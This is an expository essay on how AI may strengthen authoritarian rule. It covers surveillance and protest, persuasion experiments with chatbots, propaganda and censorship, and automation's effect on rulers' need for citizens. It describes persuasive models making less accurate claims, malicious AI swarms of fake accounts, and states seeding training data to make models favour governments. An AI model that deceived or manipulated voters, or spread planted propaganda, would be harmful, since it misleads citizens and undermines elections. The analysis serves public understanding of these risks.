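Facial recognition cannot have started the decline, which began before police anywhere used it on a large scale, but it may have worsened the decline since. If so, campaigns should now fail most often where police have bought the most surveillance technology, even among governments that were equally strong beforehand. That comparison would be much better evidence of AI's effect than the worldwide average is.

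### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI will never let rulers reliably pick out unknown opponents in advance. Any system that scores people for risk needs a cut-off. If the police set it low, they catch more opponents but also harass many innocent people, who learn that obedience does not keep them safe, while a high cut-off spares the innocent but misses real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Rulers can let the software act alone, which spreads its mistakes across the country, or have staff check every alert, which is slow.

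They give three reasons why better AI will not end the dilemma. First, real opponents are rare, so even an accurate system will mostly flag innocent people. Second, once people learn which words or movements attract attention, they use code words or leave their phones at home, and the system's training data goes out of date. Third, the data is distorted from the start, because officials hide unrest to look competent or exaggerate threats to look vigilant, and companies oversell their software.

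As a result, Anastasopoulos and Lian expect rulers to swing between tightening control and abruptly loosening it. They also think that much of surveillance's power comes from people censoring themselves because they imagine that everything they do is being watched, so the fear may fade once they see the system make mistakes. In 2022, for example, thousands of customers of rural banks in the Chinese province of Henan could not withdraw their savings. When some tried to travel to a protest, their covid health codes turned red, which barred them from moving around. Officials had apparently used a public health tool to block an embarrassing protest, and the news spread across the country.

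Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect. This concession is significant because many of the people who would start a protest are lawyers, journalists and veteran complainants whom the police already know. Golden Shield's blacklist tracked such people and did not need to predict anything. The dilemma applies to opponents the police have never heard of.

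### Does rarity protect unknown opponents?

The argument from rarity is weaker than the other two, despite its mathematical form. In Anastasopoulos and Lian's example, ten people in a population of a million are real threats. If the system correctly classifies 99% of threats and 99% of innocent people, it flags nearly all ten threats, but it also flags about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat.

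But the police could run a second check on the 10,000 or so people flagged by the first, and a third on those still flagged. The first might look at whom people phone, the second at what they write, and the third at where they travel. If each check is 99% accurate and its errors are independent of the others', about 100 innocent people would remain on the list after the second check and about one after the third, along with nearly all the real threats.

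Repeated checks can correct wrongful flags only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. Suppose a tenth of the people wrongly flagged at first would fail every check. A dissident's innocent sister might be one of them, because she phones, writes to and visits him. The other nine tenths were flagged through ordinary errors that a new check can correct.

| Checks | Real threats still flagged | Innocents flagged if errors are independent | Innocents flagged if a tenth of the errors are shared |
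|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 1,090 |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 1,001 |

If the checks make the same errors, adding a third or even a tenth achieves almost nothing. Running the same model three times on the same messages would be an extreme case of this.

Even 10,000 false alarms may not bother a ruler much. If each file takes an hour to check, five clerks could review them all in about a year. The burden becomes serious if the system produces a new list every day, or if the police start visiting all 10,000 people. The dilemma is much milder for a ruler who doesn't mind sending police to a thousand wrong homes than for one who worries about public opinion.

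Extra checks cannot help surveillance find people who have not yet decided to protest. In Granovetter's model, someone with a threshold of 500 joins a protest only once 500 other people are in the street. Until then, that person may have no plans and no contact with activists, and may not know what they would do, so a search for people who are already conspiring will not find them. Kuran's model explains why the Iranian revolution surprised even Khomeini, and no file on any one Iranian would have revealed that it was coming.

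### What more capable AI would change

Advanced AI would help surveillance most with the rarity of the people it is looking for, because it makes extra checks easier. These checks used to need trained staff, but a model can now read a person's messages, purchases and travel records in minutes for very little money. It can also consider an innocent explanation, such as a family visit, which a keyword filter cannot do. This would also remove some of the errors that different checks have in common, but not those that come from the records themselves. For example, if two people share a phone, every model that reads its data will mix them up.

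AI weakens some methods of evading surveillance more than others. Code words protected people because censors and simple filters took days to learn them, but a language model can often work out a new one from context within minutes. Meeting in person without a phone still works better, although leaving a phone at home on the evening of every protest is itself a clue. Relying on face-to-face meetings also slows a movement down, because organisers cannot reach thousands of strangers that way, so precautions that protect a small group may still prevent a large protest.

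Falsified data is the hardest problem for a ruler. Zhang's research suggests that AI can catch a grid worker who reports a patrol that never happened. AI can do less about the officials who decide what counts as a threat. If local police met past quotas by arresting harmless complainants, a model trained on those arrests will learn to flag more people like them. Citizens also write less truthfully when they are more certain that the government reads their messages, so better surveillance can leave a ruler with worse information about what people think.

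A ruler who does not know when an uprising would come can still make one less likely if the police remove enough of the people who would move first and frighten the rest. The dilemma is therefore a good argument against perfect prediction, but a weaker one against the claim that AI lowers the odds of successful protest. The city studies suggest that even the facial recognition of the 2010s made small protests less likely, but the two most important tests so far suggest that surveillance could not stop a large one.

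### China's White Paper protests, 2022

In October 2022 a man hung banners from Sitong Bridge in Beijing, attacking the government's covid restrictions and calling for the removal of the "dictator". Censors quickly removed pictures of the banners. On 24 November a fire in a block of flats killed ten people in Ürümqi, a city that had been under lockdown for more than three months. Many Chinese people believed that covid barriers had trapped the victims. Over the next few days, crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for censors to search for but which people understood.

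China was the most heavily surveilled large country in the world, yet its surveillance did not stop people from gathering. A possible explanation, based on the threshold model, is that the lockdowns had made life miserable for hundreds of millions of people at once. Many people's thresholds for protesting therefore fell together, and arresting known activists could not stop others from joining. Carrozza and colleagues add that resistance to the restrictions had been growing for months in many places, despite heavy censorship.

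Surveillance worked better afterwards. Police filled the protest sites, stopped people to search their phones, and called or visited others whose phones had been nearby. They detained some participants, and the crowds did not return. On 7 December the government dropped most of its restrictions, as most of the protesters had wanted. It did so partly because of the protests and partly because the policy was failing and very expensive.

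The protests ended without the police firing on the crowds. Concessions, a heavy police presence and the ability to identify people afterwards all contributed, though nobody can say exactly how much each did. Identification also affects people's willingness to join the next protest. Someone who went in November because the crowd seemed to offer anonymity, and then got a call from the police in December, will want a much larger crowd before going again.

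### Iran, 2022 to January 2026

In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, a young woman, died in custody after Iran's morality police arrested her over her headscarf. Protests under the slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" lasted for months, and security forces killed hundreds of people. The government then used AI-driven street cameras to detect women without headscarves. Anastasopoulos and Lian count this effort as a failure of control through AI, because many women kept going out bareheaded.

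It did fail, because the cameras could find far more offenders than the state was able or willing to punish. The calibration dilemma was not the cause, since an uncovered head is easy to see and many women went uncovered openly. Better recognition would only have lengthened the list of offenders. Surveillance deters people only if the state follows it with punishment, and mass disobedience makes punishment difficult.

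Protests over the collapse of Iran's currency began at the end of December 2025 and grew in January into the largest since 1979, with crowds in all 31 provinces. The authorities shut down the internet, which kept protesters from seeing one another online but also cut off much of the data that digital surveillance relies on. Security forces then shot large numbers of people. The government has acknowledged about 3,100 deaths, while Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll may have exceeded 30,000. They also report that foreign Shia militias took part in the crackdown.

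The regime ended this uprising by killing protesters. Cameras did not deter people from protesting, although they may have helped the police find survivors later. The regime depended on having enough men willing to shoot, which *Government power when rulers need fewer people* discusses.

In both countries, the surveillance of the early 2020s could not stop people from protesting once a grievance was severe and widespread. The two cases don't show how often surveillance works, since protests that it prevents never become famous. More capable AI might have detected the first gatherings in Shanghai or Tehran sooner, but the police in both countries knew about the protests within hours. They struggled because too many people had come.

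### Protesters with the same tools

Opposition movements have also used AI, so far mostly to inform people and protect one another. In June 2024 a Kenyan developer built a chatbot that explained, clause by clause, the tax bill young people were protesting against. After Venezuela's disputed election that July, journalists used AI-generated presenters to read the news so that the police could not arrest a human presenter. In 2020 a Belarusian activist used AI to identify masked riot police by reconstructing their faces.

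These uses help, but Anastasopoulos and Lian acknowledge that repressive governments have far more resources than activists do. Activists who use a commercial model have to send sensitive questions to a company's servers, and the company can change its prices or withdraw access. They could instead download an open model and run it on a laptop, where the police can't see what they ask. But many of the best open models come from Chinese companies, and outsiders cannot easily check what restrictions or biases those companies have built in.

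AI could help protesters most by helping them arrive together. A service could let people promise privately to turn up if at least 10,000 others did, then tell them all once enough had promised. That would fill the gap in Granovetter's second crowd without anyone having to go first. The software would be simple, but people would have to trust whoever ran the service and believe that the promises were real. AI makes this harder, because a security ministry can now create thousands of convincing fake supporters. The ministry could use them to make false promises or to learn who else had signed up. Trade unions and churches solve this problem better because their members know one another.

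Protesters have the best chance of matching the government where they can still meet legally. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let the authorities ban Budapest's Pride march and use facial recognition to identify people at banned events. That June well over 100,000 people marched anyway, many more than usual, and the police later said they would not fine them. The threat may have kept some people away, but it gave others a reason to come, and the size of the crowd made it impractical to punish everyone.

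Courts can sometimes limit the use of surveillance technology. In 2019, Moscow police used facial recognition in the metro to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had protested alone. In 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this had violated his right to privacy. Russia had stopped recognising the court by then, so the ruling is more useful to protesters in countries where the police still follow court rulings.

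## Propaganda and voters' ability to remove a government

Most governments that erode democracy still hold elections they could lose. To vote such a government out, people have to find out how it has performed, believe that someone else could do better, and expect enough other voters to agree. The losers then have to accept the result. Propaganda can interfere with each of these four steps.

A government can persuade voters that it deserves another term, or that its opponents are dangerous. It can flood public debate with its own messages, and with posts from fake citizens who make it look more popular than it is. It can censor news that would lose it votes. And it can make people so distrustful that they find a true report of corruption no more believable than a false one. AI could help with each of these. The evidence is stronger for persuasion, which researchers have tested in large, careful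 experiments, than for distrust, where claims come mostly from surveys and single cases.

### How well chatbots persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models, the programs behind chatbots. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and then rated it again. On average, the conversation moved them 9.4 points towards the model's position, compared with people who had no such conversation. Talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36–42% of the effect of talking to it remained.

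Giving the models personal information about each voter added less than half a point to their persuasive effect, although many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments in this way. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than generic ones. Larger models were more persuasive, but training them with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI trained the later one differently after building the basic model.

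Models told to use facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried a method in which a model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o. A government that cannot buy the best models could therefore still build a persuasive one.

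The most persuasive models were often less accurate. Across all the models, 81% of claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, but the figure was only 62% for the newer version of GPT-4o when it was instructed to argue with facts. A model told to invent facts became less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that a model that has to give a great many facts eventually runs out of good ones.

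Opinions about famous candidates are harder to change. In an experiment before the 2024 election, 2,306 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2–3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The conversations seldom changed how someone planned to vote.

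The same team ran experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. A chatbot supporting the candidate a participant liked less moved that person by about 10 points. The effect was also at least 10 points for a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Perhaps voters there had weaker opinions, whereas almost every American had already made up their mind about Trump. Participants in these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), so the results do not depend on people mistaking the AI for a human.

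### Better than a champion debater

Newer models are more persuasive than people who are very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. AI moved opinions by about 13 points, the debaters by 8, the canvassers by 7 and ordinary people by less than 5. The debaters still lost when they returned after having a chance to practise against the AI.

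The advantage came mostly from speed. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants could barely detect falsehoods, and whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation.

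The effect extended to donations. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children persuaded people to give the charity about 7 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while AI persuaded people to give 21 pence more.

But most of the effect on opinions had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation in January would therefore do little for a government facing an election in October. Nobody has tested the effect of hundreds of conversations over several years, which is closer to how people use chatbots.

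### From the experiment to the election

Countries with nearly half the world's population held elections in 2023 and 2024, and many commentators predicted that AI would disrupt them. AI had no obvious effect on most results. Sceptics think this was predictable, because changing many people's votes is difficult with any technology. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 49 field experiments from the United States and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom people voted for. In a 2020 American experiment, voters saw an average of 754 online adverts over eight months, and turnout changed by less than half a percentage point among either candidate's likely supporters.

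Persuasion is weaker outside experiments, partly because voters, unlike participants paid for their attention, can close the window. Voters also hear from the other side, from friends and from the news, and most have supported the same party for years. Fake accounts have the added difficulty of reaching the people they need to persuade. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the Russian accounts that tried to influence Americans on Twitter in 2016. One per cent of users saw 70% of the material, and the researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout.

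How much a party's chatbot can change an election depends heavily on how many voters use it. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose 5% of voters talk to the chatbot, and one in 20 of them switches to the party from its main rival. Then 0.25% of voters have switched, which changes the gap between the parties by half a percentage point because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. Half a point would not have been enough for Jair Bolsonaro to win even Brazil's very close election of 2022.

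Newer models weaken one part of the sceptics' case, because they persuade better than people do. Labelling a message as AI-generated also does not seem to make it less persuasive. But better arguments do not ensure that people will listen, and the steep decline in their effect after a few months is what sceptics would expect.

More importantly, hundreds of millions of people now choose to talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a company or government that controlled a popular chatbot would already have an audience. It could also influence people who had not asked a political question. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist, gave Science News the example of a chatbot that, when asked about dinner, mentions that a dish is a candidate's favourite.

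There is still little systematic evidence from real campaigns. Researchers at New York University, writing for Brookings, describe building an archive of American campaigns' AI material because so little data existed beyond a few notorious deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings). Hendrix (2026) notes that millions of people were using chatbots to find election information before the American midterms, but we cannot tell from this whether any votes changed. The sceptics' best evidence comes from democracies, mostly the United States, where no government controls what voters hear.

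### Hungary's one-sided AI campaign

Hungary's election of April 2026 is the best recent test of what happens when a government uses far more AI than its opponents. The governing party, Fidesz, and its allies produced most of the AI-generated political material, according to Political Capital, a research institute in Budapest. One realistic video, viewed about 1.5 million times on two Fidesz pages, showed a girl waiting for her father to come home from a war, and then his capture and execution. Pro-government media circulated an AI-written "programme" for Tisza, the main opposition party, which included a tax on pets.

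*Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, describes a telephone survey of 1,000 adults that Political Capital ran in late March, less than three weeks before the vote. The survey found that 73% had seen manipulative AI content on social media. Of those who had come across deepfakes, 37% said they had believed one at some point, and 52% said they had been unsure whether a video was real.

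But Fidesz's main message did not spread beyond its own supporters. Fidesz claimed that Ukraine and the West wanted to drag Hungary into the war. Among government supporters, 78% believed this, but 62% of all Hungarians rejected it. The share of Hungarians who thought war was an immediate danger fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026, even though Fidesz was campaigning on warnings of war.

Political Capital suggests that voters were tired of the deepfakes, and reports that 90% thought it unacceptable to use them in politics. This is weak evidence, because people can disapprove of deepfakes and still believe one. It seems more important that voters could see a plausible replacement for the government. By June 2025, 53% thought Péter Magyar, Tisza's leader, would be a competent prime minister, compared with 44% for Viktor Orbán, and more people expected Tisza to win than expected Fidesz to. Magyar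 also warned voters about smears before they appeared, which made some of the smears less effective.

Publishing more material did not bring Fidesz more attention either. On some platforms it posted two to three times as much as Tisza, but in the final week Magyar's Facebook posts got about 50% more reactions, comments and shares than Orbán's. Fidesz had also lost its biggest advantage, paid advertising. In the first nine months of 2025, it and its allies paid €9.2 million for 87% of the political advertising on Google and Meta in Hungary. Then both companies stopped selling political adverts in the European Union.

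No survey can measure how many votes the videos won, and fact-checkers writing in Tech Policy Press warn against drawing large conclusions about disinformation from one result. Fidesz was also campaigning on platforms that it did not own and that its opponents could use too.

### Faking public support

Propagandists used to have to choose between producing a lot and producing something believable. The news site DC Weekly shows how AI can let them do both. It claimed to be American but was part of a Russian influence operation. Its operators mostly copied articles from other sites until September 2023, then used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles with a political slant. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) found that the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the change, on a wider range of subjects.

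Next, 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine that the site published before and after it began using AI. Both sets made readers agree more with the articles' arguments. The AI-assisted articles were very slightly less persuasive, but the difference could easily have been chance, and readers of both sets found the site equally credible. The operators may have changed other things at the same time, so AI may not account for all of the extra output.

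The study did not measure how many Americans read the site or changed their votes. The site's most successful story falsely claimed that President Zelenskyy of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of Congress. It was one of about a dozen carefully crafted inventions, while the rewritten articles mostly served to make the site look like a real newspaper. AI therefore made the site easier to disguise, but the spread of its propaganda still depended mostly on a well-crafted false story.

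Schroeder and colleagues warn of a more sophisticated method, which they call a malicious AI swarm. One person could run thousands of fake accounts, each with its own personality and memory. With hardly any supervision, the accounts would pursue the same aim in different words and adjust to how people responded. Platforms usually catch fake accounts because they post the same thing at the same time, which the accounts in a swarm would not do.

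A swarm could protect a government by making opposition seem rare, without persuading anyone that the government's policies were good. Kuran argues that before revolutions, people hide their opposition because they think few others share it. Something similar happens in elections. If most voters believe that everybody else supports the ruler, donors avoid the opposition, good candidates do not stand, and some opposition supporters do not bother to vote. Orbán benefited for years from the belief that he could not lose. Swarms could also send journalists or candidates so much abuse that they leave public life.

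This remains a warning about what could happen. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms and governments respond, and *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which discusses Mali and Ethiopia, still treats swarms as a plausible near-future development. Campaigners' current uses of AI are often less devious. *Generative Propaganda*, a different study from the similarly titled one by Wack and colleagues, found through interviews in India that political consultants and influencers made their use of AI obvious, partly to avoid legal trouble.

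Platforms can make swarms more expensive by checking who opens accounts and looking for subtler signs of coordination. But fake users can raise the engagement figures that platforms sell to advertisers, so platforms may not look very hard. They have even less reason to look if the government that regulates them runs the accounts.

### Censorship that reaches chatbots

Censorship keeps voters from learning things that would count against the government. If people get their news from chatbots, a government can censor the answers by giving orders to the companies that run them. China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023, and Chinese chatbots commonly either refuse to discuss the killings of June 1989 or repeat the official account.

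Governments can also affect foreign chatbots without giving orders. Models learn from text on the internet, and in a country without a free press much of that text comes from the state. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examined whether this changes what models write. It found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large public training collection closely matched material that the Chinese state had written or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

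The researchers then trained a freely available model on more of this state material. After as few as 6,400 documents, when asked about Chinese politics in Chinese, it gave a more favourable answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time. Results from commercial models were consistent with the same effect. Nine people compared these models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's government in about 75% of cases. Across 37 countries, models also gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

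The training experiment makes this persuasive, because the comparisons between languages could have other explanations. For instance, Chinese speakers might write more favourably about their government even without state media. The percentages measure how often the answers leaned towards the government but not how strongly, and the study did not test whether the answers changed anyone's vote. The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the researchers, later found that newer models were more likely to complete distinctive phrases from state media correctly. That shows they have memorised more of this material, though a model can memorise a slogan without favouring the government in its answers.

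Russia appears to be trying to do this. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, publishes millions of articles that few people read. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found some of them in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Developers filter the archive before they use it, so a chatbot will not necessarily repeat an article that appears there.

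This makes the effects of old-fashioned censorship last longer. When a government closes a newspaper, people can no longer read it, and future models have fewer critical articles to learn from. The effect should be largest in languages spoken mainly in one country, because exiles and foreigners write less in them. It could spread further as Chinese models become popular abroad (see the section on cooperation among authoritarian governments).

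### Romania and the danger of distrust

A fake usually does limited damage if voters can check it quickly. During Ireland's presidential election in 2025, a widely shared deepfake showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. It caused confusion, but she was still on the ballot and won. General distrust of recordings is harder to fix. If voters think any recording might be fake, a minister filmed taking a bribe can say the video was made with AI, and a losing government can say its opponents manipulated the voters.

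Suspicion of manipulation can interrupt an election, as it did in Romania in 2024. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate polling at about 5%, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November. On 2 December the Constitutional Court refused to annul that result. Two days later the president declassified intelligence reports that described a coordinated campaign for Georgescu on TikTok. On 6 December the court cancelled the whole election, after Romanians abroad had started voting in the second round.

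The court ruled as it did partly because it suspected that Georgescu's campaign had broken the financing rules, since campaigns cost a lot, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory. OSW (2024), a Polish research centre, considered the evidence vague and the procedure doubtful. Elena Lasconi, Georgescu's opponent in the second round, accused the court of trampling on democracy. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) called the ruling unprecedented in Europe.

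Nothing published so far shows that generative AI was decisive in Romania's election, although people often cite it as one that AI overturned. The known methods of promoting Georgescu were coordinated accounts, paid influencers and TikTok's recommendations, and no one has shown how many votes they won him. Romanians were angry with the established parties, which could explain much of his support.

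The court may have been right to act, since covert funding is a good reason to doubt an election. The authorities later barred Georgescu, who had come first, from standing again. Voters still got to choose a president within six months, and in May 2025 they elected Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest. The precedent is dangerous elsewhere because a ruler who has just lost could also claim that AI or foreigners deceived the voters, and would have loyal judges to back the claim. More convincing fakes would make that claim easier to believe. An election court can guard against this by publishing its evidence and requiring proof that the manipulation was large enough to matter.

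### Why control of platforms and models matters

If both parties can buy the same AI, much of its effect should cancel out. Lin's team found that chatbots could gain support for either Harris or Trump, so two equally active campaigns might leave the race roughly unchanged. Voters would still hear more false claims from both parties, but neither would be harder to vote out.

The effects do not cancel out if one side controls what people see. In the earlier invented example, a party's chatbot reached 5% of voters. If the government instead controls an assistant that 40% of voters use, and one in 20 of those users switches to its side, the government gains 2% of the electorate and improves its margin by 4 points, even though the assistant is no more persuasive than the party's chatbot. The opposition can't respond with its own chatbot if the government keeps it off people's phones.

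A government can gain this advantage without building the best model, by licensing only obedient companies, threatening to cancel other companies' contracts, or putting its preferred assistant into schools and public services. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every party could buy the models, developers would have a similar power because they could decide which positions the models argue for. Voters and journalists have some chance of noticing a bias in a democracy with several competing developers, but are much less likely to notice it where one company dominates and depends on the government.

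The most vulnerable countries are probably those where elections are still close but the government already controls most of the media. In a closed autocracy, votes don't decide who rules, so swaying them changes little, and a ruling party in a healthy democracy would struggle to control enough platforms. In these vulnerable countries, an advantage of a few points at every election could keep a government in power for another decade. Judging by past recoveries, that would make a return to democracy far less likely.

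Even there, what people see for themselves limits the effect of propaganda. Political Capital thinks Fidesz lost partly because its messages could no longer outweigh voters' experience of falling living standards and poor public services. More persuasive AI could delay such a loss, but someone who has waited a year for an operation knows from experience that the hospitals are bad. Propaganda is more useful for hiding things that voters cannot observe, such as whether a judge took orders or who received a contract.

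### AI that helps voters judge

The skills that make chatbots good at propaganda can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a model argued with 2,190 Americans against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not weakened two months later. Most attempts to change such beliefs have done much worse. However, the participants had agreed to the conversation, and many people who distrust the media would refuse.

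Automatic fact-checking has done less well. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) found that a model correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but its verdicts did not make readers better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. When the model wrongly called a true headline false, readers became less likely to believe it. A model that spots most false headlines can therefore still do harm, particularly if it casts doubt on a true report of corruption.

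AI may also help people discuss politics. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a Google DeepMind system that works like a mediator. Small groups of British people wrote down their opinions on a divisive question, and the system drafted a statement that it predicted the group would support. The members criticised the draft and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. The experiments involved more than 5,000 people.

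Similar tools could help voters compare candidates. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* describes a tool for party members that uses existing chatbots with carefully written instructions, and warns that the chatbots may still be biased or confidently state falsehoods. Such a tool could help an opposition choose a stronger candidate, and having one was a large part of why Orbán's opponents defeated him.

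All these tools work only if people can trust whoever runs them. A mediator that quietly left out criticism of the president would still produce agreement, and a fact-checker controlled by the interior ministry would be worse than none. Schroeder and colleagues add that people who want to improve debate cannot use fake identities or stir up anger as freely as manipulators do. Voters in a democracy can check a chatbot's answer by asking other companies' chatbots and reading independent journalism. Where the government permits only one chatbot and has closed the newspapers, voters have no easy way to tell whether its answers are trustworthy.

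## Government power when rulers need fewer people

A ruler who has lost an election or faces mass protests in the capital can stay in power if enough people keep obeying him. They have to alter the count, arrest the winner, guard the television station and perhaps shoot protesters. This takes thousands of helpers, some of whom may refuse. Advanced AI could reduce the number of helpers a ruler needs.

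### How dependence on people limits a ruler

In March 1920, right-wing troops marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Army commanders would not fire on them, so the elected government fled and called a general strike. Trains and newspapers stopped, ministry officials ignored Kapp's instructions, and the central bank would not pay out money on his signature. He gave up after four days because, although he had enough soldiers to hold the streets, he could not run the country without the cooperation of workers and officials.

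Taxpayers have had similar power over rulers. In an essay on early democracies for the forum LessWrong, Sophia and Arslan trace England's parliament back to barons who rebelled in 1215, partly over taxes, and to a parliament of 1295 that helped establish the idea that new taxes needed broad consent. In France, Louis XVI summoned the Estates-General in 1789 because the state was bankrupt, and then lost control of the assembly.

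Sophia and Arslan also suggest that rulers became more dependent on people as states grew. Government became too complicated for a small group to run, and armies came to consist mostly of ordinary citizens. A ruler who wanted a more capable state therefore had to employ more people, any of whom might refuse an order. With advanced AI, a government could become more capable while employing fewer people.

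### Why elites conceded the vote

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have the best-known theory of why elites gave ordinary people the vote. In the simplest version of their model, the rich receive a share θ of national income, and a revolution would destroy a share μ and leave the rest to the poor. The poor would go from 1 − θ to 1 − μ, so they gain from a revolution if θ is greater than μ. For example, if the rich receive 60% of income and a revolution would destroy 30%, the poor would go from 40% to 70% of the original income.

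The rich could try to prevent revolt by promising higher wages or welfare. But the poor can threaten revolt only occasionally, for instance in a slump or after a lost war, and the rich could break the promise once the danger had passed. Giving the poor the vote is a more believable commitment because they can then set taxes in later years too. The rich accept this when they would lose less from it than from repression. Earl Grey, whose government widened the British electorate in 1832, said he wanted reform to prevent the necessity of revolution.

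Industrialization gave the rich less to lose from democracy. A factory is harder for voters to divide up than a landowner's estate, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gained from the schools and clinics that voters wanted, because healthy, literate workers produced more.

Automation could reverse much of this. If wages fell and profits rose, voters would want more redistribution, so democracy would cost the rich more. Repression would cost less. Higher inequality would also make revolt more tempting. In Acemoglu and Robinson's simple model, a revolt succeeds once people organise it, but it might fail against automated police.

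### The argument from automation

The claim that automation removes the limit on rulers rests on four premises:

1. Democracy arose and lasted largely because rulers needed many people to fight, work and pay taxes.
2. AI and robots will do much of what rulers needed those people for.
3. Rulers who need people less will concede less, and will take back what earlier rulers conceded.
4. Laws, habits and rival powers will not stop them.

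Von Knebel focuses on the first two. In his review, he lists the factors that helped democracies arise and last, then considers how large-scale automation would affect each one.

| What helped democracy | What automation could do | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Growth that narrowed the gap between rich and poor | Raise growth but concentrate wealth among owners of chips and data | Studies disagree about AI's effect on inequality |
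| Mass armies | Replace many soldiers with drones | Some soldiers will remain necessary, and rebels may get drones too |
| Educated workers | Make their skills less valuable | AI development itself has depended on scarce talent |
| Innovation | Let AI do the inventing under any regime | Evidence that democracies innovate more was already mixed |
| Success in war | Make soldiers' motivation matter less | Democracies may win partly because they choose their wars carefully |
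| Better information and decisions | Let autocracies analyse everything centrally | Censorship may spoil the data |

Von Knebel thinks the last of these advantages is the most likely to disappear. He also worries that the effects would reinforce one another, because richer elites would have more to lose from redistribution, work harder to block it, and become richer still.

### Did rulers concede democracy because they needed people?

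The historical evidence for the first premise is mixed. Von Knebel finds little correlation between an armed population and democracy, contrary to a popular version of the premise, which holds that governments respect citizens who own guns. Libyans had about 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet the rebels who overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 needed NATO air support. So democracy may not lose much if AI makes private guns useless against the state.

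There is stronger evidence that mass armies helped extend the vote, since European countries passed many of their suffrage laws around major wars. Britain gave the vote to all men over 21 in 1918, partly because the old rules required a year's residence in one place and would have excluded men who had been away fighting. But Sophia and Arslan point out that this explanation doesn't fit women's suffrage well. Parliament enfranchised only some women over 30, although most of the women who had supported the war effort were younger. Decades of campaigning probably did more to win women the vote than gratitude for their war work.

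Other countries became democratic by different routes. The Allies rebuilt West Germany's political system after defeating Nazi Germany. Japan's rulers adopted a constitution in 1889 partly to persuade Western powers to revise unequal treaties, though the emperor kept final authority. France's Third Republic survived after 1870 largely because its opponents could not agree on a replacement. India became a democracy while it was poor and mostly rural, without ever conscripting its citizens. Von Knebel deliberately focuses on transitions that rulers led or assisted, which makes elites' calculations look more important than they would in a full sample.

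Rulers' need for people therefore seems to be one of several causes of democracy. If that need disappeared, democracy would be less likely but still possible. But the danger to existing democracies does not depend on how they began, because even a country that got its elections from an occupying army needs officials to count the votes and soldiers to accept the result.

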